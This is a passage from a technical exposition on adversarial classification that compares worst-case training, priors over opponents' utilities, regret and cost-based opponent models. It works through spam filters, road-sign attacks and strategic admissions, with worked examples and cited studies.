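| Preference orders | worst single ranking | all errors | all errors |

Finding the worst single ranking is still feasible with ten labels. There are 3,628,800 rankings, but a program doesn't need to check them all. The loss for a true label depends only on which labels rank above it, so the program can build the ranking from the top down and consider just 1,024 sets of labels. With 43 labels there are almost nine trillion such sets, and the problem is NP-hard as the number of labels grows.

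These distinctions affect how to interpret an experiment on preference orders in an appendix by Ehrenberg and colleagues. In the set-up, they describe one random ranking for each of ten instances, which suggests training against a single known utility. But when they discuss the results, they say the uncertainty set contains every preference order. In that case the learner would need one ranking for all true labels, because a row-by-row search would turn the method into adversarial training. The description of the set-up is more specific, and drawing rankings at random makes sense if each instance trains against one ranking. On that reading, the experiment is evidence about the value of knowing an opponent's ranking, not about protection against an unknown one.

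A separate problem is that their utility formula also assigns a gain of 1 to the correct label. Under the do-nothing rule, an opponent with this utility would never disturb a correctly classified photograph. The opponent is a threat only if the ranking is strict and the correct label brings no gain.

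## Beliefs about the opponent, least favourable priors and regret

An uncertainty set records only which utilities the learner regards as possible, not how likely each one is. The car maker may think that either a yield-seeking or a speed-seeking opponent could alter its stop signs, but that the yield-seeking one is more likely. It can express this belief as a probability distribution over utilities, which statisticians call a prior because it describes what someone believes before seeing the evidence.

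A learner with a prior $\pi$ minimises the average loss instead of the worst one:

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\pi}\big[L_u(f)\big].$$

Ehrenberg and colleagues mention the option of assigning probabilities to the opponent's possible utilities. Their hedged training is an example, since it puts most of the probability on one utility and spreads the rest evenly over others. Goodfellow's comparison of a defended model with an undefended one is another example, where the two possibilities are an opponent who wants any error and no opponent. The known-utility reading is the special case in which the adversarial utility has probability 1.

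Let $p$ be the probability that the car maker's opponent is yield-seeking, and $1-p$ the probability that it is speed-seeking. As before, classifier A has an error of 0.2 against both, B has 0.5 against the speed-seeking opponent only, and C has 0.5 against the yield-seeking opponent only.

| Probability $p$ of a yield-seeking opponent | Best classifier | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | C | $0.5p$ |
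| 0.4 to 0.6 | A | 0.2 |
| Above 0.6 | B | $0.5(1-p)$ |

A learner who takes the worst case over the same two opponents also picks A. So the prior changes the car maker's choice only if the car maker is fairly confident about which opponent it faces.

The learner has to average the losses, not the utility tables. Averaging the two tables produces one that assigns a utility of $p$ to "yield" and $1-p$ to "speed limit 45". An opponent with that table gains from every wrong label, so it does as much harm as one with the adversarial utility and causes an error of 0.4 against A, whereas the correct average is 0.2.

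The error rate also depends on how often the same opponent targets more than one label, not only on how likely each label is to be a target. Suppose an allowed change can make a classifier label a stop sign as either "yield" or "speed limit 45", and each of these labels is a target for half of all opponents. If half of the opponents want only "yield" and the other half want only "speed limit 45", every opponent causes an error. If half want both labels and the other half want neither, only half of them do.

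### Simulating the opponent's decision

Adversarial risk analysis is a method for making decisions against an intelligent opponent. Its advocates object to the usual game-theoretic assumption of common knowledge, under which each side knows the other's utilities and beliefs. *Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) calls this assumption unrealistic in security, where attackers have no reason to reveal what they want. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) adds that game-theoretic solutions tend to be conservative. Game theorists can relax common knowledge by giving players a prior over each other's types, but they usually still assume that all players share the same prior.

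Adversarial risk analysis takes the point of view of one side only. As Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) explain in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, the analyst puts probability distributions on the opponent's goals, resources, beliefs and reasoning, then solves the opponent's problem under that uncertainty. Naveiro and colleagues apply this to a spam filter, which faces senders who add harmless words to their messages:

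1. Draw a utility for the spammer from the prior, along with the spammer's beliefs about which altered messages the filter will catch.
2. Find the alteration that gives this spammer the highest expected utility.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times. The share of draws in which the spammer turns message $x$ into message $x'$ estimates the probability of that alteration, $p(x\to x')$.
4. When $x'$ arrives, consider every message that could have been the original, and label $x'$ as spam if

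$$p(\text{spam})\sum_{x}p(x\to x')\,p(x\mid\text{spam})\;>\;p(\text{innocent})\,p(x'\mid\text{innocent}).$$

The right-hand side has no sum because innocent senders don't alter their messages in the model. The inequality applies when all the filter's errors are equally bad. If blocking an innocent message is worse than letting spam through, the right-hand side gets a larger weight.

The spammer's beliefs are the hardest part to model. They depend on what the filter will do, which depends on the filter's model of the spammer, and so on without end. Naveiro and colleagues stop this regress after one round by assuming that the spammer's estimate is close to the filter's own. The road-sign game avoids this difficulty because an opponent who has seen the classifier knows what it will output, so only the opponent's utility needs a prior.

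Naveiro and colleagues tested the method on 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, each represented by the presence or absence of 54 words. A simulated spammer could add one word to each message. The method labelled 91.9% correctly, compared with 76.1% for naive Bayes, a standard filter that does not account for attacks. When the spammer could add two words, a faster approximation of the method scored 90.4%, 82.4% and 95.8% on three collections of emails, compared with 72.4%, 53.4% and 80.0% for naive Bayes.

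Those results show that modelling an attacker is better than ignoring it, but they don't show that using a prior over attackers is better than assuming the worst case, because the baseline, naive Bayes, does neither. The prior was also unusually accurate. The filter assumed that the spammer's gain from a missed spam message had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the simulated spammer's gain was exactly 5.

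In a second, more informative experiment, Naveiro and colleagues varied the spammer's beliefs about the filter and compared their method, which uses a prior, with a game-theoretic filter that treated those beliefs as known. The two performed about equally when the spammer's beliefs were close to the assumed ones, and the method with a prior did better when the assumed beliefs were far off. Its accuracy stayed above 87%, but it performed worse when it assumed more uncertainty than there was. The experiment left the spammer's utilities unchanged, so it doesn't show what happens when the prior over utilities is wrong.

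The method is slow because the filter has to run a simulation for every possible original of every message. If spammers could change any of the 54 words, each message would have $2^{54}$ possible originals, about 18 quadrillion. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) therefore moves the simulation into training, for classifiers that have gradients. The method then resembles adversarial training, but with attacks drawn from a model of the opponent instead of the worst attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, recommends this approach.

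Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, put the probability distribution on the attacks, not on the utilities behind them. They show that ordinary adversarial training is the limiting case in which one attack has probability 1 and the learner chooses a single set of network parameters. They trained two networks to recognise handwritten digits, one on a one-step attack with random noise added and the other on the same kind of attack without the noise. Against a much stronger 50-step attack, the first was 67% accurate and the second 14%. Adversarial training normally uses attacks of several steps, so the second network represents it poorly, and the comparison is better evidence for adding noise to a weak attack than for replacing the worst case with an average.

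A distribution over utilities has the advantage over a fixed distribution over attacks that the simulated attacks change with the classifier, because each simulated opponent still plays a best response. Arce and colleagues can get the same effect only if they let the distribution of attacks depend on the network.

### Games in which the learner has a prior

Game theorists model uncertainty about an opponent's aims as a Bayesian game. *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems* (Großhans, Sawade and colleagues, 2013) applies this idea to regression, where the learner predicts a number instead of a label. The adversary can alter the data, and its objective conflicts with the learner's without being the exact opposite.

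Guo, Jordan and Lin (2021) describe the model in detail in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*. For each input $i$, the adversary wants the prediction to be near some target $z_i$, and a private weight $c_i$ measures how much it cares. In the simplest version, its total cost is

$$\sum_i c_i\,(\text{prediction}_i-z_i)^2+(\text{total squared change to the data}).$$

The learner knows the form of this cost but has only a prior over the weights. In a Bayesian equilibrium, the learner chooses the model that minimises its own average cost over the prior, and the adversary chooses the best alteration for its actual weights. If the prior puts all its probability on one set of weights, the result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone.

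In this game, unlike in adversarial training, the two sides choose at the same time. There may then be no equilibrium, or there may be several, and with several the learner cannot tell which one to prepare for. Großhans and colleagues found conditions for a unique equilibrium, but only for quadratic costs like the one above. Guo and colleagues extended the result to other smooth, convex costs. The extended result generally does not cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex in the network's parameters. Guo and colleagues also point to a 2006 model by Aghassi and Bertsimas, in which players know a bounded set of possible payoffs but no distribution over it. That model resembles the unknown-opponent reading.

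Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, study a classifier that has to detect fraud or spam. Each type $i$ of attacker has its own utility and appears with probability $p_i$. They prove that in equilibrium the defender's strategy $\beta$ solves

$$\max_\beta\;\min_\alpha\;\sum_i p_i\,U_i(\alpha,\beta),$$

where $\alpha$ is the attackers' strategy and $U_i$ is the defender's payoff against type $i$. The defender averages over the types of attacker but assumes the worst about what each type does. This combination works because every attacker in the model gains exactly what the defender loses, apart from the cost of false alarms. A yield-seeking opponent doesn't fit the model, since it ignores many errors that hurt the learner.

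### Where the prior comes from

A learner may have no good basis for its probabilities. Spreading them evenly doesn't solve the problem, because there are many ways to do so. Take a classifier with ten labels and a correctly classified photograph from which the opponent can reach three of the nine wrong labels. The chance of an error depends heavily on what the learner treats as equally likely:

| Prior | Chance of an error |
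|---|---|
| Every single-target opponent is equally likely | 0.33 |
| Every table of zeros and ones is equally likely | 0.875 |
| Every gain is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1 | 1 |

All three priors assume zeros on the diagonal. Under the third, a gain of exactly zero has probability zero, so practically every opponent prefers any error to a correct label. A learner with this prior ends up doing adversarial training, even though it only minimises an average.

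Defenders of priors can reply that the alternatives rest on judgements too. A learner acts as if no opponent could have a given utility when it leaves that utility out of its uncertainty set, and as if it were certain about everything when it assumes common knowledge. A prior at least makes the assumption explicit, and the learner can widen the prior to express doubt. The exact numbers may not matter much either. If the car maker can say only that $p$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, it should still pick A.

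This reply is weaker when the choice depends on the exact value of $p$. A car maker who believes that $p=0.7$ picks B, with an average error of 0.15 instead of A's 0.2. If the opponent is speed-seeking, B's error is 0.5. The car maker has risked an extra error of up to 0.3 for an expected improvement of 0.05, which it calculated from a value of $p$ that it may have guessed.

Priors are most convincing for systems like spam filters, which face many attackers. Past messages provide some evidence of how common each aim is, and an average over attackers describes how the filter will perform overall. A car maker worried about one unknown vandal has little evidence, and with only one attacker the errors will not average out. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2022) note in *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* that statisticians often suggest worst-case procedures to cautious people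 in that position.

### When a worst-case choice matches a belief

The two approaches are closer than they look, because a learner who prepares for the worst case often makes the same choice as one who holds a particular prior. For any uncertainty set $U$,

$$\max_\pi\,\min_f\,\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\pi}\big[L_u(f)\big]\;\le\;\min_f\,\max_{u\in U}L_u(f),$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all priors on $U$. On the left, the learner knows the prior before it chooses a classifier. On the right, it has to choose one classifier that limits the error against every utility in $U$. The extra information can't hurt, so the left side is never larger.

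A prior that achieves the maximum on the left side of the inequality is a least favourable prior. *Teaching decision theory proof strategies using a crowdsourcing problem* (2019) describes it as the prior that makes a good result hardest to obtain, even for a learner who responds to it optimally. If the two sides are equal, any classifier with the lowest worst-case error is also optimal against the least favourable prior. Wald built much of his theory on this link.

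For A, B and C, both sides equal 0.2. Every $p$ from 0.4 to 0.6 is least favourable, and A is the best choice against each of these priors. A theorem from Lehmann and Casella's textbook gives a quick check. If a procedure is optimal for some prior and has the same expected loss in every state of the world, it has the lowest worst-case loss and the prior is least favourable. Classifier A is optimal at $p=0.5$ and has an error of 0.2 against both opponents, so it meets both conditions. *On the Bayesness, minimaxity, and admissibility of point estimators of allelic frequencies* (2015) uses the same theorem to estimate how common gene variants are.

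The equality can fail if the learner has fewer classifiers to choose from. With only B and C, the worst-case error is 0.5 for either, but the average error at $p=0.5$ is 0.25. Suppose we add classifier D, which has an error of 0.3 against each opponent. A worst-case learner picks D, but no prior makes D the best choice, because under every prior either B or C has an average error of 0.25 or less.

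The car maker can close the gap by tossing a coin to choose between B and C. Each opponent then causes an average error of 0.25, which is lower than with D. This works even if the opponent examines the car first and adapts its stickers to the result, because its goal was fixed before the toss.

Keeping the result secret could even raise the average error to 0.5, because stickers that a yield-seeking opponent designs for C can also cause errors on B.

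The minimax theorem states that the two sides are equal whenever the set of unknown states is finite and the learner can randomise. Duanmu and colleagues use an old counterexample to show that this can fail for infinite sets. In an equivalent version, the statistician and Nature each name a whole number, and the larger number wins. Whoever chooses second can win almost every time by naming a large enough number, even if the other side picks at random. *Bayesimax Theory* (2025) lists conditions that rule out such cases. The set of priors must be compact, which roughly means that it is bounded and includes its limits, and the average loss must satisfy continuity and convexity conditions.

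Utilities can violate the continuity condition. Under the do-nothing rule, an opponent who gains 0.001 from an error will cause it, but one who gains exactly zero won't, so the loss jumps down when the gain reaches zero. The finite version of the theorem is enough, because with zeros on the diagonal, the 0-1 loss depends only on which wrong labels are targets, and a finite list of labels allows only finitely many combinations of targets.

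However, a least favourable prior is not evidence about the opponent. Suppose the car maker has only B and C, and its engineers improve C until its error against the yield-seeking opponent falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The least favourable prior then moves from $p=1/2$ to $p=2/3$. Improving C does not change who tampers with road signs, so a real belief about the opponent should stay the same.

With the universal set $\Lambda$, the adversarial utility is the worst one for every classifier, so a prior that gives it probability 1 is least favourable. The two sides of the inequality are then equal for any collection of classifiers, finite or infinite, and this requires neither randomisation nor a minimax theorem.

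Statistics has a classical parallel. In 1973 Huber and Strassen studied tests that decide which of two sets of probability distributions produced some data, for example when a small share of the measurements may be corrupt. For a broad class of such sets, they showed that a least favourable pair exists, with one distribution from each set. The best test for that pair also protects against every other combination. The same pair works whatever the test's threshold, much as the adversarial utility is the worst for every classifier. The parallel is not exact, because the pair is only certain to be the worst for tests based on the ratio of the probabilities its two distributions give the data.

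The equality for $\Lambda$ concerns only what the opponent wants. If the opponent had to choose its change before seeing the classifier, randomisation would matter even against the adversarial utility. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with inputs on a line. Half the inputs are blue and lie at 0. The rest are red, split equally between $-1$ and $1$. One classifier outputs "red" only to the left of $-1/2$, and another only to the right of $1/2$. The opponent can move each input by up to 1, which is enough to make every answer wrong against either classifier alone.

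If the learner chooses between the two classifiers by a hidden coin toss, the error falls to 0.75, because the opponent has to move each blue input either left or right, and each direction fools only one of them. Meunier and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the order of play stops mattering once both sides can randomise. Their example doesn't show that the mixture is a good defence, though, because a classifier that always outputs "red" has an error of only 0.5.

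### Regret

So far the learner has judged a classifier by its loss. It could instead use its regret, which is how much worse the classifier does than the best one available against the same opponent:

$$\text{regret}_u(f)=L_u(f)-\min_g L_u(g).$$

A minimax-regret learner picks the classifier with the lowest worst-case regret. Under this rule, the two readings of adversarial training no longer agree.

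Suppose the learner has two classifiers, G and H. G has an error rate of 0.3 whatever the opponent does. H has an error rate of 0 on unaltered inputs, 0.2 against each single-target opponent, and 0.4 against an opponent with the adversarial utility.

| | No interference | Single-target opponent | Adversarial opponent | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of G | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Loss of H | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
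| Regret of G | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Regret of H | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

On the known-utility reading, the learner picks G whether it minimises the worst loss or the worst regret. It considers only one opponent, so computing the regret subtracts the same number, 0.3, from both losses. On the unknown-opponent reading, the learner picks G if it minimises the worst loss and H if it minimises the worst regret.

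The proof that the readings agree depends on the inequality $L_u(f)\le L_{u_{\mathrm{adv}}}(f)$, which still holds. But the best achievable loss is also at least as high against the adversarial utility as against any other. Regret is the loss of $f$ minus the best achievable loss, so it can be smaller against the adversarial utility. For G, regret is zero against the adversarial opponent and largest when there is no interference.

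A learner with a prior doesn't have to choose between the two standards. Its average regret is its average loss minus a number that is the same for every classifier, so both rank the classifiers in the same order. When the opponent either has the adversarial utility or does nothing, G is the better choice only if the probability of the adversarial utility is above 3/4.

That probability is also least favourable for regret. At 3/4, G and H both have an average regret of 0.075. The learner can guarantee the same average regret by picking G with probability 1/4 and H with probability 3/4. A prior that gives one utility probability 1 cannot be least favourable here, because a learner who knows the opponent's utility can choose the best classifier and have no regret. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) proves a similar result for decisions about collecting data, where the strategy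 with the lowest worst-case regret is optimal against a prior that spreads its probability over more than one state of the world.

Ehrenberg and colleagues call adversarial training unnecessarily conservative. This is in effect a complaint about regret, because they compare adversarial training with what a learner could achieve if it knew the opponent's aims. Worst-case loss suits a car maker that has to promise an upper limit on misread signs, while regret suits one that mainly wants to avoid giving up accuracy for protection it turns out not to need.

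Regret has drawbacks of its own. It depends on which other classifiers are available, including ones that nobody would choose. Consider three classifiers and the usual two opponents:

| Classifier | Error, yield-seeking opponent | Error, speed-seeking opponent | Highest regret without N | Highest regret with N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| M | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| N | 0.7 | 0 | – | 0.6 |

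If only J and M are available, the learner picks J. Adding N makes it switch to M, although N is the worst of the three by this standard. Choosing by worst-case loss or average loss cannot produce such a switch, because a classifier's loss does not depend on which others are available.

Regret is also harder to train against, because computing it requires the lowest achievable loss for every utility in the learner's set. Finding these losses generally means training a separate classifier for each utility. A dominating utility doesn't remove this work, because an opponent who causes the highest loss need not cause the highest regret.

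## Opponents who pay to change their inputs

Until now, every change in the perturbation set has been free for the opponent, and every other change has been impossible. Many real opponents can make almost any change but pay more for larger ones. A spammer who adds enough innocent words will get past most filters, but the extra words dilute the advertisement. Such an opponent picks the change with the highest gain after subtracting its cost,

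$$\delta\in\arg\max_{\delta}\;\big[u\big(y,f(x+\delta)\big)-c(x,x+\delta)\big],$$

where $c(x,x')$ is the cost of turning $x$ into $x'$. A perturbation set is the special case in which each change costs either nothing or an infinite amount.

Researchers introduced costs to the field through models of a known opponent. Those who began studying worst-case classifiers at about the same time didn't need costs, because they didn't try to describe what an opponent wanted. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled a spammer with a budget in *Adversarial Classification*. They wrote that they knew of no earlier systematic approach to opponents who adapt, although researchers had already published worst-case classifiers.

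### A spammer with a budget

Dalvi and colleagues describe a game between a filter and a spammer. The spammer gains when a spam message gets through the filter, and pays for each feature changed in the message. The filter gains from correct labels, loses from wrong ones, and may also pay to measure a feature. The measurement cost is almost zero for email, but it would matter in counter-terrorism, where collecting information takes staff and equipment.

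In the experiments, the spammer gained 20 for each message that got through and lost 1 for each word it added, so it could add about 20 words before the losses outweighed the gain. The filter gained 1 for each correct label and lost 1 for each spam message it missed. It lost 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate message it blocked, depending on the experiment.

Both players know all these numbers, and the spammer also knows the probabilities that the filter has learned. However, the spammer assumes that it faces an ordinary naive Bayes filter, which expects no attack. The new filter knows that the spammer assumes this, and works as follows:

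1. For a given spam message, find the cheapest alteration that would get it past naive Bayes.
2. If the alteration costs less than the spammer would gain, assume that the spammer makes it. Otherwise, assume that the spammer sends the message unchanged.
3. When a message arrives, add up the probabilities of all the spam messages that this spammer would have turned into it. Use the total as the probability that a spam message looks like this one.

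Naveiro and colleagues later did a similar sum with a prior over spammers, whereas this filter is certain about how the spammer will respond.

Dalvi and colleagues tested the filter on a linguistics mailing list with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. With a penalty of 10 for blocking a legitimate message, the two filters missed these numbers of spam messages:

| Attack | Naive Bayes | Filter that expects the spammer |
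|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | – |
| Added words | 481 | 93 |
| Words replaced by synonyms | 408 | 164 |

When the spammer added words, naive Bayes missed every spam message. The new filter missed 93, one fewer than naive Bayes had missed without an attack, and it blocked no legitimate messages, while naive Bayes blocked two. It did so well partly because it was designed for a spammer who would disguise any message that naive Bayes would catch, so it could treat an undisguised message that looked like spam as legitimate.

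The same inference makes the filter fragile, because step 3 gives a probability of zero to spam that is sent unaltered by a spammer who could have disguised it. The spammer in the model could afford to disguise every spam message in this collection, so a filter that applied the formula exactly would let through all 387 plain spam messages that naive Bayes catches. Dalvi and colleagues acknowledge that neither side is likely to know the other's numbers in practice, and leave strategies that tolerate imprecise knowledge for later work.

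They also let the two sides keep adapting to each other, with the spammer always assuming the latest filter was naive Bayes. When the spammer could only add words, the game never settled. The spammer added the words most typical of legitimate email, so the next filter stopped counting those words as evidence of legitimate email. The spammer then dropped them, and the filter after that counted them again.

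### Worst-case classifiers of the same years

*A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 2002) assumes that the learner knows only the mean and covariance of each class (roughly, the centre and spread of its examples). The classifier minimises the highest probability of error over all distributions with those means and covariances. This approach can be very cautious. If the boundary lies two standard deviations from the mean of a class, a bell-shaped distribution puts about 2.3% of the class on the wrong side, but the worst distribution with the same mean and covariance puts 20% there.

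A 2003 report by El Ghaoui, Lanckriet and Natsoulis, *Robust classification with interval data*, is closer to adversarial training. According to *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011), it assumes that each input lies somewhere in a box around its recorded value, and the classifier minimises the worst-case loss over these boxes. This is the adversarial training objective with a box-shaped perturbation set, which Mądry and colleagues applied to neural networks 14 years later.

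Brückner and Scheffer treat both models as zero-sum games against an adversary who wants to maximize the learner's loss, which assumes that the opponent's utility is known. Lanckriet and colleagues instead justify their classifier by saying that they make no further assumptions about the distributions. This is closer to assuming an unknown opponent, because it doesn't require anyone to be hostile.

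### Stackelberg prediction games

Brückner and Scheffer brought costs and worst cases into one framework. In their Stackelberg prediction game, a filter gives each email a score, with high scores indicating spam. Once the learner has committed to the filter, the sender of each email minimises

$$\ell_{\text{sender}}(\text{score after the change})+\frac{\rho}{2}\,(\text{distance moved})^2,$$

where $\rho$ sets the price of alterations and $\ell_{\text{sender}}$ is the sender's own loss. They compared three versions of this loss:

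- In the worst-case version, the sender's loss is the negative of the learner's loss, so the sender wants the filter to be wrong.
- In the linear version, the sender's loss is the score itself. Every sender wants a lower score and moves by the same amount to get it.
- In the logistic version, the sender's loss is $\ln(1+e^{\text{score}})$. This is close to zero for low scores, so senders whose emails already look innocent have little reason to change them.

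The logistic version distinguishes between senders without information about who is a spammer. At the lowest price tested, the simulated senders added an average of 14.6 words to each spam message and only 1.4 to each legitimate one, although both kinds of sender paid the same price.

Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on 400 older emails at a time and tested them on later emails from four collections, three of which covered several years. The logistic version did significantly better than the worst-case version 48 times and significantly worse 9 times. The linear version did significantly better than the worst-case version 46 times and significantly worse 17 times. But the worst-case version significantly beat ordinary logistic regression, which doesn't account for alterations, 29 times and never lost. On these emails, filters designed for a selfish sender did better than those designed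 for a hostile one, which in turn did better than those designed for no adversary.

Two features of the test limit that conclusion. The real senders were responding to the filters then in use, not to those in the experiment, so the test measured how well each model handled general changes in spam over time. The worst-case version also doesn't meet the conditions for the efficient solution method that Brückner and Scheffer derived, so some of its losses may be due to a harder optimisation problem.

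In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), from the same group, study a game in which both sides choose at once. They say that a worst-case strategy is justified when the two sides' known interests are directly opposed, and is overly pessimistic otherwise. They give the example of a fraudster who wants to profit from stolen account details, which is not the exact opposite of what an email provider wants. Their argument is an objection to the known-utility reading. It doesn't rule out a worst-case strategy for a learner who doesn't know the sender's loss, because their game requires both sides to know each other's losses.

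They add that a Stackelberg game is usually pessimistic too, because email providers don't publish full descriptions of their filters. A learner can therefore be too cautious about the opponent's knowledge as well as the opponent's goals.

### People who want to be accepted

Hardt and colleagues introduced a model of strategic classification in which each person gains $u$ from being accepted and pays $c(x,x')$ to change their features from $x$ to $x'$. A person makes a change only if it turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than $u$. Here, a person's reach means the greatest distance they can move their features before the cost equals $u$, so lower costs give a longer reach.

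In the setting without costs, a dominating utility could represent a whole set of opponents. Something similar holds for spammers if every message they alter is spam. Lower costs can then only let more spam through a given filter, so the lowest possible cost is always the worst case. For applicants, lower costs can either increase or reduce errors, because they let unqualified people pass but also let qualified people correct a mistaken rejection.

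Suppose a school accepts everyone whose score reaches a threshold. Half of the applicants are unqualified and score 0, and half are qualified and score 3. The school doesn't know whether applicants can raise their scores by up to 1 or up to 2.

| Threshold | Error if changes are dear (reach 1) | Error if changes are cheap (reach 2) | Worst of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
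| 4.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Training only against expensive changes might produce a threshold of 1.5, which unqualified applicants can reach when changes are cheap. Training only against cheap changes might produce a threshold of 4.5, which qualified applicants can't reach when changes are expensive. The worst-case cost depends on the threshold, so the school can't train against one cost and rely on that to cover the other.

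The school also cannot simply assume that applicants are malicious. An opponent who wants any error and can move scores by up to 2 in either direction would cause an error of at least 0.5 at every threshold. If the threshold is above 2, this opponent can lower the qualified applicants' scores to 1 so that they are rejected. If it is 2 or lower, the opponent can raise the unqualified applicants' scores enough for them to be accepted. The adversarial utility is still the worst case, but using it leads the school to conclude that no threshold is better than accepting everyone. A school that knows what applicants want and is unsure only about their costs can set the threshold at 3 and make no errors.

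### A slightly wrong cost

Strategic behaviour need not reduce accuracy if everyone has the same reach and the learner knows it. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2024) proves this for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. The learner finds the best classifier for unaltered data and raises its threshold by the reach. The new classifier then accepts exactly the same people as the original would have if nobody had changed their features. In the school's case, a threshold of 1.5 becomes 2.5 if the reach is 1 and 3.5 if it is 2. Applicants may still be worse off, since a qualified applicant who scores 3 has to pay for half a point to pass a threshold of 3.5.

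The difficulty arises when the learner is unsure of the cost. It could learn the cost by deploying one classifier after another and watching how people respond, as several earlier methods do. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld consider cases where the learner has only one attempt or must avoid even one bad round, such as financial regulation or vaccination during an epidemic.

They prove that even a tiny error in the cost can be disastrous on some data. Take any two different costs, and call the one that lets people move further in the relevant direction cheap and the other dear. For any $\epsilon$ from 0 to 1/2, there is a distribution of people, a share $\epsilon$ of them qualified, with these properties:

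- For each cost, some classifier makes no errors.
- Any classifier that makes no errors under the cheap cost has an error of $\epsilon$ under the dear one.
- Any classifier that makes no errors under the dear cost has an error of $1-\epsilon$ under the cheap one.

In the last property of the printed theorem, the same cost appears twice by mistake. The version given here follows the proof.

An example with scores on a single scale shows how the proof works. Suppose 90% of applicants are unqualified and score 0, while 10% are qualified and score 0.005. If the learner believes the reach is 1, it sets a threshold between 1 and 1.005 so that only qualified applicants can pass. But if the reach is really 1.01, every unqualified applicant passes too, and the error is 0.9. If the learner instead believes the reach is 1.01 when it is really 1, it sets a threshold between 1.01 and 1.015, nobody can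 pass, and the error is 0.1.

The data in the proof are chosen after the learner's mistake. If the learner had estimated the reach as 1.009 instead of 1, a difference of 0.005 between the groups would have been safe, and the proof would have worked only with a smaller difference. So the theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for all data, but it doesn't imply that small errors in the cost are disastrous for any particular school. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld reply that many distributions have this effect and that the harm fades gradually as the data move away from them. Still, in all of these distributions, qualified and unqualified people are very close together relative to the error in the learner's estimate.

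Such data don't strongly support worst-case training either. A learner who prepares for reaches of both 1 and 1.01 would choose the higher threshold, with a worst-case error of 0.1. That is much better than 0.9, but rejecting everyone would also give a worst-case error of 0.1.

### The same mistake on ordinary data

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's second theorem uses more natural data. Qualified and unqualified people are equally common, and their features follow bell-shaped distributions with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The centres of the two groups lie at distance $m$ on either side of a midpoint. Let $\epsilon$ now stand for the learner's error in estimating people's reach along the line between the centres. The wrong estimate adds

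$$\Phi\Big(\frac{m}{\sigma}\Big)-\frac12\Big[\Phi\Big(\frac{m-\epsilon}{\sigma}\Big)+\Phi\Big(\frac{m+\epsilon}{\sigma}\Big)\Big]$$

to the classifier's error, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The formula has two terms in $\epsilon$ because a misplaced threshold causes more errors in one group and fewer in the other.

If $m$ is $2\sigma$, the best possible error is 2.3%, and the formula gives these increases:

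| Error in the estimated reach | Added error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| $0.1\sigma$ | 0.05 |
| $0.5\sigma$ | 1.4 |
| $\sigma$ | 5.7 |
| $2\sigma$ | 22.7 |

A small misestimate does almost no harm here, and the harm at first grows roughly with the square of the misestimate. When the learner's estimate is off by 1%, the added error reaches 22.7 points only if people can move their inputs by $200\sigma$, which is 50 times the distance between the centres of the two groups.

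Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld are more worried because they have in mind data with many features, some of which cost very little to change. Suppose the cost of moving a feature by a distance $d$ is $\sqrt{\lambda}\,d$ and acceptance is worth 1, so the reach is $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$. If the learner takes $\lambda$ to be 1.01 when it is 1, it estimates the reach as 0.995 instead of 1. If it makes the same absolute error when $\lambda$ is 0.01, taking it to be 0.02, it estimates the reach as 7.1 instead of 10. They plot examples in which the added error rises towards one half as the number of features grows. The theorem is therefore a serious concern for a classifier that relies on many features with very low costs, and a minor one for a classifier that uses a few features with high costs.

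A learner might try to be safe by assuming that inputs are easier to change than they probably are. This protects a spam filter, but it leads a school to set its threshold too high and reject qualified applicants, as with the threshold of 4.5.

### Training against a set of costs

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld instead train against an uncertainty set of costs. The cost of a change depends on its length, after a matrix $\Sigma$ has stretched some directions and shrunk others:

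$$c(x,x')=\phi\big(\|\Sigma^{1/2}(x'-x)\|\big).$$

Here $\phi$ is a nondecreasing function, and $\|\cdot\|$ is a measure of length, such as Euclidean length. The learner doesn't know $\Sigma$, but in the version their algorithms use, it knows an interval containing the price of changing each feature. It also knows $u_*$, the greatest stretched length at which acceptance is still worth the price.

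A linear classifier with weights $\beta$ gives each person a score, and the largest increase in score that anyone can afford is $u_*\|\beta\|_*$, where $\|\beta\|_*$ is the dual norm of the weights. If the cost of a change is its Euclidean length weighted by $\Sigma$, the dual norm equals $\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\beta\|$, so a feature adds most to it when the feature has a large weight and costs little to change. For example, if two features have weights 3 and 4 and each costs 1 per unit to change, the dual norm is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. If the second feature costs twice as much to change, the dual norm falls to $\sqrt{3^2+2^2}\approx3.6$.

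The training loss includes this increase directly. With $y=1$ for a qualified person and $y=-1$ for an unqualified one, the loss is
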